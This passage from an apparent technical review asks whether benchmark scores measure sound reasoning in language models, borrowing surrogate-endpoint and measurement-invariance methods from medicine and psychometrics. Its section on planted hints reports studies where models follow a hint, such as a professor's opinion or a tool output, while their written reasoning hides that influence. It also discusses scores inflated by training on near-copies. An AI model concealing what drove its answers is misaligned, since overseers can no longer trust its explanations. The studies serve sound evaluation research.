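If any false step makes a solution invalid, $v$ in the physics study is 0.55 and $g$ is 24/107, or 0.22, which gives the 84% above. For o3-mini, the best olympiad model by this measure, 48.3% of answers were right and 14.3% of those had correct solutions, so $v$ is about 0.07 and $g$ about 0.44. Olympiad answers are evidently easier to guess, but lowering $g$ alone to the physics value would raise o3-mini's 14% only to 25%, while raising $v$ alone to the physics value would raise it to 73%.

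Most of the difference therefore lies in $v$, but better models may not explain all of it. Mahdavi and colleagues required complete proofs, whereas Yeadon and colleagues accepted true claims without proof. The solution $f(x)=kx$ fails the olympiad standard but might well pass the physics one, since it need not contain a false statement. No one has marked both sets of solutions by both standards, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from better models.

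The formula also applies when a model attempts problems far beyond its ability. Deng (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts*, ran models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters 4,096 times on each problem from the American AIME contest, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Deng examined 239 right answers to problems that at least one of the models had never solved, and found that 231 of those answers rested on wrong reasoning. Two AI models did most of the judging, so the doubts above apply to the exact count.

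On one of these problems, a model reached the right answer in 74 of its 4,096 attempts. An AI judge considered five of those solutions rigorous and the other 69 wrong. Invalid arguments reached the right number less than 2% of the time, but they were so much more common than valid ones that they produced most of the right answers. A right answer is therefore weakest as evidence of sound reasoning on problems at the edge of a model's ability, which are also the problems benchmark designers look for when older tests become too easy.

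Engineering problems allow a more mechanical check. Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025), in *ENGTRACE*, generated problems from 150 templates and used a program to recompute the models' written arithmetic. Among the five highest-scoring models, between 0.6% and 14.3% of correct answers contained a calculation the program flagged. Across all eleven models, the highest rate was 23.2%. An expert confirmed 171 of 189 flags as real errors.

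These rates measure careless errors in the arithmetic a model shows more than bad reasoning, and they depend on how much arithmetic it shows. When the researchers planted 60 misstated rules in solutions with correct answers, the automatic checks that used no AI judge caught none of them. Marking only the final answer can also be too harsh. Among the four lowest-scoring models, solutions with wrong final answers contained 46% to 59% of the intermediate quantities in the reference solutions.

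When a solution contains an arithmetic error but reaches the correct answer, the model may have used a number other than the one it wrote down. For example, a solution might say that 3.7 × 4.2 = 15.45 but give a final answer that matches the true product, 15.54.

### Planted hints

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* that written steps can be valid without being faithful to the computation behind the answer. Researchers usually test faithfulness by planting something that changes the answer and checking whether the written reasoning mentions it.

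*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) gives the example of a multiple-choice question about which culture built temple mounds. When asked normally, a model correctly picks "Mississippian". When the prompt adds that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is "Hohokam", the model switches to that. In one response it writes that Mississippian seems the best fit but that it should respect the professor's choice. In another it just asserts that the Hohokam built the mounds. A second model judges whether each response admits that the professor's opinion influenced the answer, and repeating the opinion doesn't count as admitting this.

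DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek trained to reason at length, mentioned the influence in 59% of such switches. The company's comparable model without that training did so in 7%. But R1's rate fell to 25% when the hint was a black square beside one of the options, and to nearly zero when the user asked, "Are you sure?" A model's rate of faithfulness therefore varies with the kind of hint.

In a later experiment, *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) put six kinds of hint into 498 questions and tested 12 models with downloadable weights. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. The hints came from a 2025 experiment by Chen and others, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged them 25% of the time and R1 39%. A keyword search of the *Lie to Me* results found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the answers that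 followed, so a user who sees just the answer would miss most of them. The measured rate also depends on the scoring method, since three automatic methods applied to the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

The newest of these studies moves the hint to places where a working AI agent might find it. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open models questions that divide opinion, along with evidence of which side the user favours. The evidence was either in the user's message or in the output of a software tool, and it was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails. They then measured

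$$u = f\,(1-d),$$

where $f$ is the share of answers that match the user's preference, $d$ is the share of those matching answers whose reasoning states a decision to follow it, and $u$ is the share that match without saying so. For every model, $u$ was higher when the evidence came from a tool, by 3 to 21 percentage points. Asking the models to name their sources narrowed this gap in seven models and widened it in four.

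Some of these silent matches may be coincidences. The researchers kept only cases where the model had taken no firm position without the evidence. If the model then picked one of two sides at random, it would match the user half the time, and the observed matching rates were between 43% and 58%. Chua and Evans avoid much of this problem by counting only changes from one definite answer to another, which rarely happened without a hint.

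### Valid arguments that did not produce the answer

In most of these experiments, the hint leads the model to a wrong answer or an opinion. Hints that lead to the right answer are more worrying for a benchmark score, because a correct answer gives the reader no reason to look further. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) therefore plants both correct and incorrect hints. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers on logic puzzles, in which R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

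A model might recall an answer from its training data, use it like a helpful hint, and write a derivation that leads to it. Every step of that derivation could be valid. Experiments with planted hints cannot reveal this, because the experimenter has to know what the hint is and be able to remove it.

Training can also encourage explanations that omit what influenced the answer. Developers have often trained models using a second model that rates whole responses. Chua and Evans used GPT-4o as a stand-in for such a rater, and it favored responses that omitted the professor's influence over those that mentioned it. A rater that sees only the response cannot detect that the model changed its answer, so mentioning the influence looks like confusion. R1's training mainly rewarded correct answers, regardless of the reasoning, which may be why R1 mentioned such influences more often.

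This doesn't mean that written steps usually have no effect on the answer. A model can follow a professor's opinion without any working, but it probably can't do a long physics derivation that way, and it may need the intermediate results on the page to continue. A direct test is to change the written steps and see whether the answer changes. Young reports that when Lanham and others did this with earlier Claude models, the effect varied substantially between tasks. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes inserting a made-up thought into a model's reasoning, such as a pretext for leaving Einstein out of an answer, to see whether the model follows it and then reports doing so. Even if the answer depends on the text, finding out what the model computed between the written steps still requires the internal interventions described earlier.

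### Proofs that a computer checks

Formal proofs remove the disagreement between graders. Every line must follow from earlier lines by one of a fixed list of rules, and a simple program can check this without reference to the intended conclusion.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) introduces ProofGrid, a benchmark built on this principle. It separates models that look alike when testers mark only their answers. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek 3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored between 87% and 92%. On one of ProofGrid's basic proof-writing tasks, they scored 35%, 49% and 94% respectively. Those models date from 2025. The newest models do well on several of the basic tasks, but the hardest tasks are far from solved.

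A score based on checking written arguments directly measures whether those arguments are valid. It does not establish that the internal reasoning was sound, because a checker would accept a valid proof that 16/64 = 1/4 even from a pupil who got the answer by striking out the sixes, which is not a valid method.

One of the five rigorous solutions in Deng's experiment illustrates the same point. The problem, from the 2026 AIME, is to find how many divisors of $17017^{17}$ leave a remainder of 5 when divided by 12. Since $17017 = 7 \times 11 \times 13 \times 17$, every divisor has the form $7^b\,11^c\,13^d\,17^a$, with each exponent from 0 to 17. The remainder is 5 exactly when $a+c$ is odd and $b+c$ is even. There are 18 choices for $c$, then nine each for $a$ and $b$, and 18 for $d$, which gives 26,244 divisors. The required answer is the last three digits, 244.

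A proof checker would accept a formal version of this argument. But the same model also produced 69 faulty arguments for the same number and 4,022 attempts that ended in a wrong number. If a developer runs a model thousands of times and keeps only the proofs that pass the checker, those proofs are valid even if the process that wrote them is unreliable. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that models often write proofs containing inferences that they reject when asked about them separately.

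## Whether the score depends on the mechanism alone

When a model's score rises after retraining, the model may be reasoning soundly more often, or its unsound processes may have become better at producing right answers. Most of the studies described so far examined only one version of a model at a time, so they could not distinguish between these explanations. Medicine's oldest formal rule for surrogate endpoints concerns this kind of comparison, between a treated group and an untreated one, but applying it to benchmarks would mean rejecting some tests that work properly. A similar rule from psychological testing suits benchmarks better.

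### Prentice's criteria

Prentice's 1989 definition counts S as a valid surrogate for T when a test of whether the treatment affects S is also a valid test of whether it affects T. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, write this as

$$P(S \mid Z) = P(S) \iff P(T \mid Z) = P(T).$$

The left side means that the treatment has no effect on the surrogate, and the right side means that it has no effect on the true endpoint. Checking the definition directly would take many trials, so statisticians use four conditions that investigators can check in one trial.

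| Condition | In words |
|---|---|
| $P(S \mid Z) \neq P(S)$ | the treatment affects the surrogate |
| $P(T \mid Z) \neq P(T)$ | the treatment affects the true endpoint |
| $P(T \mid S) \neq P(T)$ | the surrogate carries information about the true endpoint |
| $P(T \mid S, Z) = P(T \mid S)$ | once we know the surrogate, the treatment adds no information about the true endpoint |

The last condition, capture, is the hardest to meet. The first two only ensure that there is an effect to study, and Buyse and colleagues remark that any sensible surrogate will meet the third. Suppose a drug prevents strokes only by lowering blood pressure. Two otherwise similar people with the same blood pressure then have the same risk of stroke, whether or not they take the drug. If the drug also made blood clot more easily, people taking it would have more strokes than others with the same blood pressure, and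 capture would fail.

A close association between S and T is not enough for capture. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (Dean, Neufeld and colleagues, 2026) examines when doctors could judge a treatment by an AI model's forecast of heart failure, made from recordings of the heart's electrical activity before and after treatment. A forecast that is accurate for untreated patients can still miss the treatment's effect if the treatment works through something that doesn't show up in the recording. Nobody can check for this in patients whose later health is unknown.

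Capture is also hard to confirm when the outcomes are known. An investigator who finds no leftover effect of the treatment may have had too few patients to detect one. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for trial planners, therefore describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use.

### The proportion explained

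Freedman and others proposed in 1992 to estimate how much of a treatment's effect the surrogate accounts for, instead of testing whether it accounts for all of it. The investigator fits two regressions. The first predicts T from the treatment alone, and its coefficient $\beta$ is the treatment's whole effect (written $\Delta_T$ in the earlier account of why surrogates fail). The second predicts T from the treatment and the surrogate together, and its coefficient $\beta_S$ is the effect that remains among patients with the same surrogate value. The proportion explained is

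$$PE = 1 - \frac{\beta_S}{\beta}.$$

If capture holds, $\beta_S$ is zero and PE is 1. If the surrogate accounts for none of the effect, $\beta_S$ equals $\beta$ and PE is 0.

Buyse and colleagues calculated PE for two large trials that added a third drug to a chemotherapy for advanced ovarian cancer. The surrogate was the time until the cancer progressed, and the true endpoint was survival time, both on a logarithmic scale. The third drug lengthened the time to progression by about 26% ($\alpha = 0.228$) and survival by about 16% ($\beta = 0.149$). But among patients whose cancer progressed at the same time, those on three drugs died about 5% sooner ($\beta_S = -0.051$). So

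$$PE = 1 - \frac{-0.051}{0.149} = 1.34.$$

A surrogate cannot account for 134% of an effect. The figure makes sense once we split the effect in two, as in the earlier equation for $\Delta_T$. For regressions, Bujkiewicz, Thompson and colleagues (2015) give the split in *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process*:

$$\beta = \alpha\gamma + \beta_S,$$

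where $\gamma$ is the slope of T on S among patients on the same treatment. In the ovarian data, the part that goes with the surrogate is 0.200 and the remainder is −0.051, which add up to 0.149. PE is the first part divided by the total. It exceeds 1 whenever the remainder works against the total effect, and it is negative whenever the part that goes with the surrogate does.

PE is also imprecise. Its 95% interval in the ovarian trials ran from 0.73 to 1.95, which is compatible with both perfect capture and a substantial failure to capture the effect. In a trial of interferon for an eye disease, the estimate was 0.61, with an interval from −0.19 to 1.41. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* (MacCormick, Czanner and Faragher, 2015) notes that the interval is wide unless the treatment's effect on the true endpoint is more than four times its standard error. In the ovarian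 trials, the effect was less than twice its standard error. When the effect is clear enough to estimate PE well, investigators would have little need for a surrogate in that trial.

### The score comes after the reasoning

Capture suits a surrogate that lies between the treatment and the outcome:

$$Z \to S \to T.$$

A drug lowers blood pressure, and the lower pressure prevents strokes. A benchmark answer comes at the other end of the chain:

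$$Z \to T \to S.$$

Training changes how a model reasons, and the reasoning produces the answer.

Fever has the second structure, because an infection raises the patient's temperature. If an antibiotic cures the infection and the temperature falls, the lower reading correctly indicates a cure. Paracetamol also reduces the temperature, but without treating the infection. To use temperature as evidence of a cure, a doctor needs to know that the treatment affects the temperature only by acting on the infection.

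MacCormick and colleagues discuss a third structure. Doctors cannot easily see a living patient's brain, so researchers look for signs of brain disease in the retina, at the back of the eye. The same disease damages both the retina and the brain, but the retinal damage does not cause the brain damage. They conclude that a surrogate need not lie on the causal path, whereas Fleming insisted that it must. If they are right, a benchmark score could be a surrogate for reasoning, but it would still need a suitable test of validity.

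### Three models and one test

An invented example shows what goes wrong when we apply capture to a score. Suppose a test has 100 problems, and we can see which answers came from a sound process. The base model uses a sound process on 60 problems and gets 90% of those right, losing the rest to slips such as miscopying the final number. On the other 40, its heuristics give the right answer 20% of the time, so it scores 54 + 8 = 62.

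The developer makes two copies of the model. One learns the method the test problems require. The other trains on near-copies of those problems and learns to recognise them and recall their answers.

| | Base model | Taught the method | Trained on near-copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems handled soundly | 60 | 80 | 50 |
| of which right | 54 (90%) | 72 (90%) | 45 (90%) |
| Problems handled unsoundly | 40 | 20 | 50 |
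| of which right | 8 (20%) | 4 (20%) | 40 (80%) |
| **Score** | **62** | **76** | **85** |
| Share of right answers soundly reached | 87% | 95% | 53% |
| Share of wrong answers soundly reached | 16% | 33% | 33% |

The near-copy model has the highest score and the least sound reasoning, which makes it a case of the surrogate paradox. Prentice's definition does not exclude this case because it covers only whether there is an effect, not the effect's direction. Training changed both the score and the share of sound reasoning, so someone who inferred from the score that the reasoning had changed would be correct, even though the two changed in opposite directions.

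Capture requires a right answer to be equally good evidence of sound reasoning in every model, and likewise a wrong answer. The last two rows show that this fails for both trained models. We want it to fail for the near-copy model. But it also fails for the taught model, even though the test worked the same way on that model as on the base model, with the same 90% and 20%.

Writing the shares as odds shows why:

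$$\frac{P(\text{sound} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{unsound} \mid \text{right})} = \frac{P(\text{sound})}{P(\text{unsound})} \times \frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{sound})}{P(\text{right} \mid \text{unsound})}.$$

For the base model this is 1.5 × 4.5 = 6.75, or 87%. For the taught model it is 4 × 4.5 = 18, or 95%, and for the near-copy model it is 1 × 1.125 = 1.125, or 53%. The first factor is the odds that the model reasons soundly, which good teaching should increase. The second, which doctors call a likelihood ratio, is how well the test separates sound from unsound processes. Only the first factor changed in the taught model, but capture fails if either one changes.

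PE is misleading for the same reason. Suppose the developer knows that 87.1% of the base model's right answers and 15.8% of its wrong ones are sound, and assumes these shares stay the same after training. The taught model gives 14 more right answers, so the developer predicts 14 × (0.871 − 0.158), or about 10, additional sound answers. The real increase is 20, so PE is 10/20 = 0.50. For the near-copy model, the developer predicts 16.4 additional sound answers, but the model gives 10 fewer, so PE is 16.4/(−10) = −1.64.

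The values depend on the method. Freedman's linear regression gives 0.47 and −1.22. *Assessing surrogate heterogeneity in real world data using meta-learners* (Knowlton and Parast, 2026) uses a definition that needs no particular regression model and averages over the untreated group's surrogate values. That definition gives 0.43 and −0.45 here. By any of these methods, the test appears to account for only about half of the taught model's improvement, although it measured both models in the same way.

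### Measurement invariance

The taught model meets a different condition, which the near-copy model breaks:

$$P(S \mid T, Z) = P(S \mid T).$$

Measurement invariance holds if, once we know whether the process was sound, the training adds no information about whether the answer is right. It is the same condition as capture, with S and T exchanged. In the example, it requires the 90% and the 20% to stay the same. They stay the same when the developer teaches the method, but training on near-copies raises the 20% to 80%.

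Sensitivity and specificity, used earlier for instruments that measure a model's internals, are terms from diagnostic testing that also apply to the benchmark. If sound reasoning is the condition being tested for and a right answer is a positive result, the invented benchmark has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. A test for an infection can be equally accurate all year, yet a positive result is stronger evidence of infection during an epidemic, when more people have it. Doctors don't consider this a fault in the test, but they would if its specificity fell to 20%, as the benchmark's does for the near-copy model.

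Psychologists arrived at measurement invariance through disputes about fairness. *Values in Psychometrics* (Wijsen, Borsboom and Alexandrova, 2021) describes American court cases such as *Larry P. v. Riles*, in which the court found IQ tests racially biased against African American children. Schools had placed these children in inferior classes because of their scores. Test bias became an important research topic from the 1970s onward. Psychometricians, who study the statistics of mental tests, consider a question biased if equally able people from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. A test is invariant if it contains no such questions. For a benchmark, the groups correspond to versions of a model, and ability corresponds to the soundness of the model's reasoning process.

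According to *Measurement invariance within and between individuals*, if a test is invariant, anything that affects the answers does so only through the ability the test measures. In other words, Z affects S only through T. Training on near-copies opens another route from Z to S, because the model can recall an answer without reasoning.

Invariance and capture conflict in general, not only in this example. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove a version of this for algorithms that score people in two groups. The proof carries over to two models, A and B, that reason soundly on shares $p_A$ and $p_B$ of the problems, where the shares differ and neither is 0 or 1:

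1. Assume capture. Every right answer then has the same probability of being sound in both models, and so does every wrong answer. Call this probability $f(S)$. Its average over all of a model's answers is that model's share of sound ones, $p_A$ or $p_B$.
2. Assume invariance as well. The average of $f(S)$ over sound answers is then the same in both models. Call it $m_1$, and call the average over unsound answers $m_0$.
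3. It follows that $p_A = p_A m_1 + (1-p_A)m_0$, and the same equation holds for B. Subtracting one from the other gives $p_A - p_B = (p_A - p_B)(m_1 - m_0)$.
4. Since $p_A$ and $p_B$ differ, $m_1 - m_0 = 1$. Both are averages of probabilities, so $m_1 = 1$ and $m_0 = 0$, and the test classifies every answer perfectly.

So if a training method changes how often a model reasons soundly, an imperfect test must violate one condition or the other. The same conflict caused a public dispute in 2016 over COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict reoffending. ProPublica objected that among people who did not reoffend, the software had labelled Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. The developer replied that defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate in both groups. They disagreed about whether fairness requires invariance, which ProPublica'sKEY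 objection concerned, or capture, which the developer's reply concerned. The choice is easier for a benchmark. We want invariance, because the test should keep measuring in the same way when the model starts to reason soundly more or less often.

### How a broken invariance distorts the score

The score follows the same formula as the inaccurate instruments described earlier. If $q$ is the share of problems a model handles soundly, $r_1$ the chance that a sound process gives a right answer, and $r_0$ the chance that an unsound one does, then

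$$\text{score} = r_1 q + r_0(1-q).$$

If training changes $q$ to $q'$ and also changes the two rates, the score changes by

$$\Delta\text{score} = (r_1 - r_0)(q' - q) + q'\,\Delta r_1 + (1-q')\,\Delta r_0.$$

Under invariance, the last two terms are zero, and the change in score is proportional to the change in soundness. For the taught model, the score rises by 0.7 × 20 = 14 points. For the near-copy model, the first term is 0.7 × (−10) = −7 points, but the increase in $r_0$ adds 0.6 × 50 = 30 points, so the score rises by 23.

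A smaller distortion can also matter. Schultzberg derives the same decomposition for an AI judge that marks the outputs of two versions of a product. In one example, the judge approves 90% of good outputs and rejects 95% of bad ones, and a new version raises the share of good outputs by 2 points, to 65%. If the judge is just 3 points less likely to approve the new version's good outputs, the measured change is 0.85 × 2 − 0.03 × 65, or about −0.25 points, so a real improvement looks like a slight decline. Adding test items reduces the random error in this figure but does not remove the bias.

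*Consequences of Disregarding Metric Invariance on Diagnosis and Prognosis Using Psychological Tests* (Blanco-Canitrot, Alvarado and Ondé, 2018) stresses that invariance is a matter of degree. For a benchmark, the tolerable amount of drift depends on the size of the gain. A 3-point shift in $r_1$ would hardly affect the conclusion about a model whose score rose by 40 points, but could reverse it for a model whose score rose by 2.

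### Testing invariance on a real model

To test invariance, researchers need to sample the model's answers before and after training and label each one for whether the process behind it was sound. They can then estimate $r_1$ and $r_0$ for both versions and compare them. The sample has to include wrong answers. Researchers who labelled only right answers in the invented example would find that 87% came from a sound process before the teaching and 95% after it, but they could not tell whether the test had changed or the model had improved.

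The labels in the study of physics solutions described earlier are close to what is needed, but they describe written arguments, not internal reasoning. The study's results correspond to an $r_1$ of 100% and an $r_0$ of 22%. Measuring both values again after further training of the same models would show whether the training had affected the test.

The earlier advice to withhold the reference answers from graders applies here too. In the invented example, a grader who calls every right answer sound and labels the wrong ones accurately would conclude that $r_0$ is zero for both the base model and the near-copy model, and that $r_1$ is 91% for one and 94% for the other. The test would seem nearly invariant, although training on near-copies had ruined it.

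Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, measured how much seeing a result can inflate a judge's apparent skill. They had AI agents write tests for known bugs in Python software, and AI judges rate how well each agent had worked. An attempt succeeded if its test failed on the faulty code, passed with the developers' real fix, and still failed when an unrelated change was made instead. Of 1,255 attempts, 208 succeeded. The largest judge, Qwen3-32B, distinguished successes from failures with an AUC of 0.728 when it saw only the record of the agent's work. Adding the result of running the agent's test on the faulty code raised the AUC by 0.103. All 208 successes were among the 722 attempts whose tests had failed on the faulty code, so this result alone ruled out the other 533. A reader who saw only the higher figure would overestimate how well the judge could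 identify successes from the record of the agent's work.

Smaller judges may not provide useful labels. Yan and colleagues made predictions from how the agent's test had run and how much computation the attempt had used. Adding ratings from four judges with 4 to 14 billion parameters did not detectably improve those predictions. Adding the largest judge's ratings improved them by 0.050, but simple counts of the agent's actions could provide most of that gain.

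Repeating the grading can also improve automatic labels. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) describes running a grading model three times on each chain of thought and recording whether all, most or any of the runs accept it. If each run wrongly accepts 20% of faulty solutions and the errors are independent, all three accept fewer than 1% of them. But the same model is likely to repeat its mistakes on the same text, so the real improvement is probably smaller. These labels also apply only to the written argument.

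Smaller shifts take more labels to detect. With 50 unsound answers from each version, the margin of error on the difference in $r_0$ would be about 16 points, so researchers would almost certainly detect a jump from 20% to 80%. To detect a fall in $r_1$ from 90% to 87%, they would need about 870 soundly reached answers from each version even to bring the margin of error down to 3 points.

A test of invariance also has to compare problems of similar difficulty. Suppose unsound processes give right answers on 30% of easy problems and 10% of hard ones, and the base model uses unsound processes on 20 of each. It gets 8 of those 40 right, so $r_0$ is 20%. If training teaches it to solve the 20 easy ones soundly, only the hard ones remain in the unsound group, and $r_0$ falls to 10%. Invariance appears to fail, but an unsound process is as likely to succeed on each kind of problem as before.

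Psychometricians cannot observe ability directly either, so they commonly estimate it from the rest of the test and then look for questions that are unexpectedly easy for one group given that estimate. This method could expose training on near-copies of a few questions. Training on near-copies of every question would make them all easier together and raise the estimate of ability. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) describes a related difficulty in comparing versions of a benchmark in different languages, because language affects how well models perform. It found no earlier systematic use of invariance testing across languages on such benchmarks. *Lost in Translation* (2026) makes simple checks of this kind, but for scores that measure social bias.

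### What someone who sees only the score can infer

A published score is a single number, but the equation for it has three unknowns. A user who assumes that $r_1$ and $r_0$ are still 90% and 20% and solves for $q$ gets 80% for the taught model, which is correct, and 93% for the near-copy model, whose true share is 50%. The user cannot tell from the two scores which estimate to trust.

A user who has evidence about just one of the rates can still set a limit. If an unsound process succeeds at most 20% of the time, a score of 85 means that the model handled at least 81% of the problems soundly, because

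$$q \geq \frac{0.85 - 0.20}{1 - 0.20} = 0.81.$$

If unsound processes could succeed 80% of the time, the same score guarantees sound reasoning on only 25% of the problems. A high score is therefore evidence of sound reasoning only to the extent that we have evidence that unsound processes would usually fail.

A low score puts an upper limit on the share of problems a model handled soundly, and this limit does not depend on $r_0$. If a sound process gives the right answer at least 90% of the time, a model that scores 62% can have handled at most 69% of the problems soundly (0.62/0.90). Training on near-copies cannot make this limit wrong, but a bad answer format can, because it lowers $r_1$. A bad format is why the small model that answered YES to every logic question scored 50%.

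The user can infer even less from a single answer. A right answer from the base model raises the probability that the model reasoned soundly from 60% to 87%. A right answer from the near-copy model, which has the better score, raises the probability only from 50% to 53%.

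## Whether changes in score predict changes in mechanism

A record of earlier retrainings could help a developer judge whether a rise in a model's score reflects better reasoning. If score and soundness had risen and fallen together across many retrainings, a new rise in score would be good evidence of sounder reasoning, even if nobody had looked inside the new model. Medical statisticians began asking for similar records across many trials because Prentice's criteria are hard to check within one.

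### Why one trial is not enough

A single trial gives one effect on the surrogate and one on the true endpoint. In the two large ovarian cancer trials described earlier, Buyse and colleagues found that the third drug's effect on survival was 0.65 times its effect on the surrogate, time to progression, both on a logarithmic scale (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.95). A doctor could multiply a new drug's effect on progression by 0.65 to predict its effect on survival, but this assumes that every drug has the same ratio. Adding more patients would make the estimate of this ratio more precise but wouldn't show how much the ratio varies between drugs.

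The invented models from the previous section show how badly such a prediction can fail. Teaching a model the right method raised its score by 14 points and the number of problems it handled soundly by 20. Training on near-copies raised the score by 23 points. A developer who had seen only the first result would expect this training to add about 33 soundly handled problems, but it reduced the number by 10.

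### The two-stage method

In 2000, Buyse and colleagues proposed using many trials and analysing them in two stages. The first stage estimates the treatment's effects separately in each trial $i$, using a pair of regressions for patients $j$:

$$S_{ij} = \mu_{Si} + \alpha_i Z_{ij} + \varepsilon_{Sij}, \qquad T_{ij} = \mu_{Ti} + \beta_i Z_{ij} + \varepsilon_{Tij}.$$

$Z_{ij}$ is 1 for a patient on the new treatment and 0 for a patient on the comparison treatment, so $\alpha_i$ is the effect on the surrogate and $\beta_i$ is the effect on the true endpoint. The second stage plots $\beta_i$ against $\alpha_i$ with one point per trial and fits a line. For AI, $i$ would index changes to a model, $j$ would index answers, and $Z_{ij}$ would show whether an answer came from the changed model or the original.

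Each stage gives a squared correlation between 0 and 1:

$$R^2_{\text{item}} = \frac{\sigma_{ST}^2}{\sigma_{SS}\,\sigma_{TT}}, \qquad R^2_{\text{intervention}} = \frac{d_{ab}^2}{d_{aa}\,d_{bb}}.$$

Item-level $R^2$ uses the variances and covariance of the two error terms, so it measures how strongly S and T are correlated among patients in the same trial on the same treatment. Intervention-level $R^2$ uses the variances and covariance of the effects $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ across trials. It is 1 if the effect on the surrogate predicts the effect on the true endpoint exactly. Medical researchers call the two measures individual-level and trial-level $R^2$.

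Buyse and colleagues tried the method on two diseases.

| | Advanced ovarian cancer | Macular degeneration |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | time until the cancer progresses | change in eyesight after six months |
| True endpoint | survival time | change in eyesight after a year |
| Units compared | 50 (hospital centres and two small trials) | 36 centres in one trial |
| Item-level $R^2$ | 0.886 | 0.483 |
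| Intervention-level $R^2$ | 0.939 | 0.692 |

They accepted time to progression as a surrogate for survival, though using it would save little time because most patients died within a year of progression. They rejected eyesight at six months as a surrogate for eyesight at one year, even though both are the same measurement. The new method was an advance because the confidence interval for the proportion explained was too wide to show whether eyesight at six months was a valid surrogate.

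Nearly all the units behind the ovarian estimate of 0.939 were centres within two trials, and all of them compared the same two treatments, so the analysis cannot show whether the relationship holds for another drug. Some centres also had very few patients. If a few patients on one treatment happen to do well, their cancer progresses later and they live longer, so chance pushes both estimated effects in the same direction. A version of the model that separates this chance variation from real differences between centres gave a similar estimate, 0.951, but with a standard error of 0.098 instead of 0.017.

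For AI, the physics solutions described earlier are enough to calculate an item-level $R^2$ for written arguments. With yes-or-no measurements, the squared correlation comes directly from the table of right and wrong answers with and without a false step:

$$R^2_{\text{item}} = \frac{(130 \times 83 - 24 \times 0)^2}{154 \times 83 \times 130 \times 107} = 0.65.$$

This figure pools three models and counts any false step as a fault. The same data cannot provide an intervention-level figure, because the researchers did not retrain the models.

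### When the two levels disagree

Some cancer drug trials have found a good item-level association but a poor intervention-level one. *Individual- and trial-level surrogacy in colorectal cancer* (Buyse, Burzykowski and colleagues, 2008) describes a set of trials in which patients whose tumours shrank lived significantly longer, yet a treatment's effect on shrinkage was a very poor guide to its effect on survival. A regulator therefore could not use shrinkage to choose between drugs, even though it could help a doctor judge how a particular patient was doing.

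Ge, Shohoudi and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluation of Individual and Trial Level Association Metrics* that analysts often find a strong individual-level association while the trial-level one falls short of the required threshold. They also describe one research team's criteria for a measure of leftover cancer cells in multiple myeloma. Under those criteria, a strong individual-level association alone could qualify a marker as "reasonably likely" to predict benefit, the grade that supports accelerated approval.

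In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg uses two constructed cases to prove that Prentice's conditions and intervention-level validity are logically independent. The paper's true endpoint is what users do, not what happens inside a model, but the proof does not depend on the choice of endpoint.

In one example, every change to a product raises its quality score by either 1 or 2 points and affects users only through the score, so Prentice's conditions hold exactly. But among the changes of each size, half help users by one unit and half harm them by one unit, so a manager who sees the score rise learns nothing about whether users will benefit.

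In the other case, each change has the same effect on the score as on the user outcome, but individual scores are noisy. Even when the score is known, knowing whether a user received the change still helps predict the outcome, so Prentice's capture condition fails. However, the average rise in score predicts the average benefit perfectly.

The model that learned the right method resembles this second case. If measurement invariance held for every kind of training, each change in score would be the same multiple of the change in soundness. Intervention-level $R^2$ would then be 1, even though capture would fail. Real training methods probably violate invariance to some extent, and a two-stage study would show whether the violations are large enough to matter.

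Schultzberg distinguishes four levels at which people validate a test. The last column of the table applies them to reasoning.

| Level | What the evidence compares | Counterpart for internal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Output | an AI judge's marks and human marks for the same outputs | do markers agree on which answers are right? |
| Cross-system | how a benchmark and human preferences rank different models | do higher-scoring models reason more soundly? |
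| Unit | surrogate and outcome for the same user in one trial | do right answers come from sound processes? |
| Trial (intervention) | changes in score and changes in outcome, across many interventions | do gains in score come with gains in soundness? |

A developer deciding whether a training method has improved a model's reasoning needs evidence at the intervention level. Developers usually have evidence at the output and cross-system levels. The studies described earlier of mismatches between answers and processes mostly provide evidence at the unit level.

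### How large an effect and how strong a correlation

A doctor cannot tell from a correlation how large an effect on the surrogate has to be to predict a non-zero effect on the true endpoint in a new trial. Statisticians therefore calculate this minimum, called the surrogate threshold effect, by drawing a 95% prediction band around the second-stage line and finding where its edge crosses zero.

Suppose that across past training methods, soundness rose by an average of one point for each point gained in benchmark score, and that individual methods varied around this line with a standard deviation of 5 points. Ignoring uncertainty about the line itself, a new method would have to raise the score by about 10 points (1.96 × 5) before the 95% prediction interval excluded a fall in soundness. If the standard deviation were 15 points, the required gain would be about 29 points, which is impossible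 for a model that already scores 80%.

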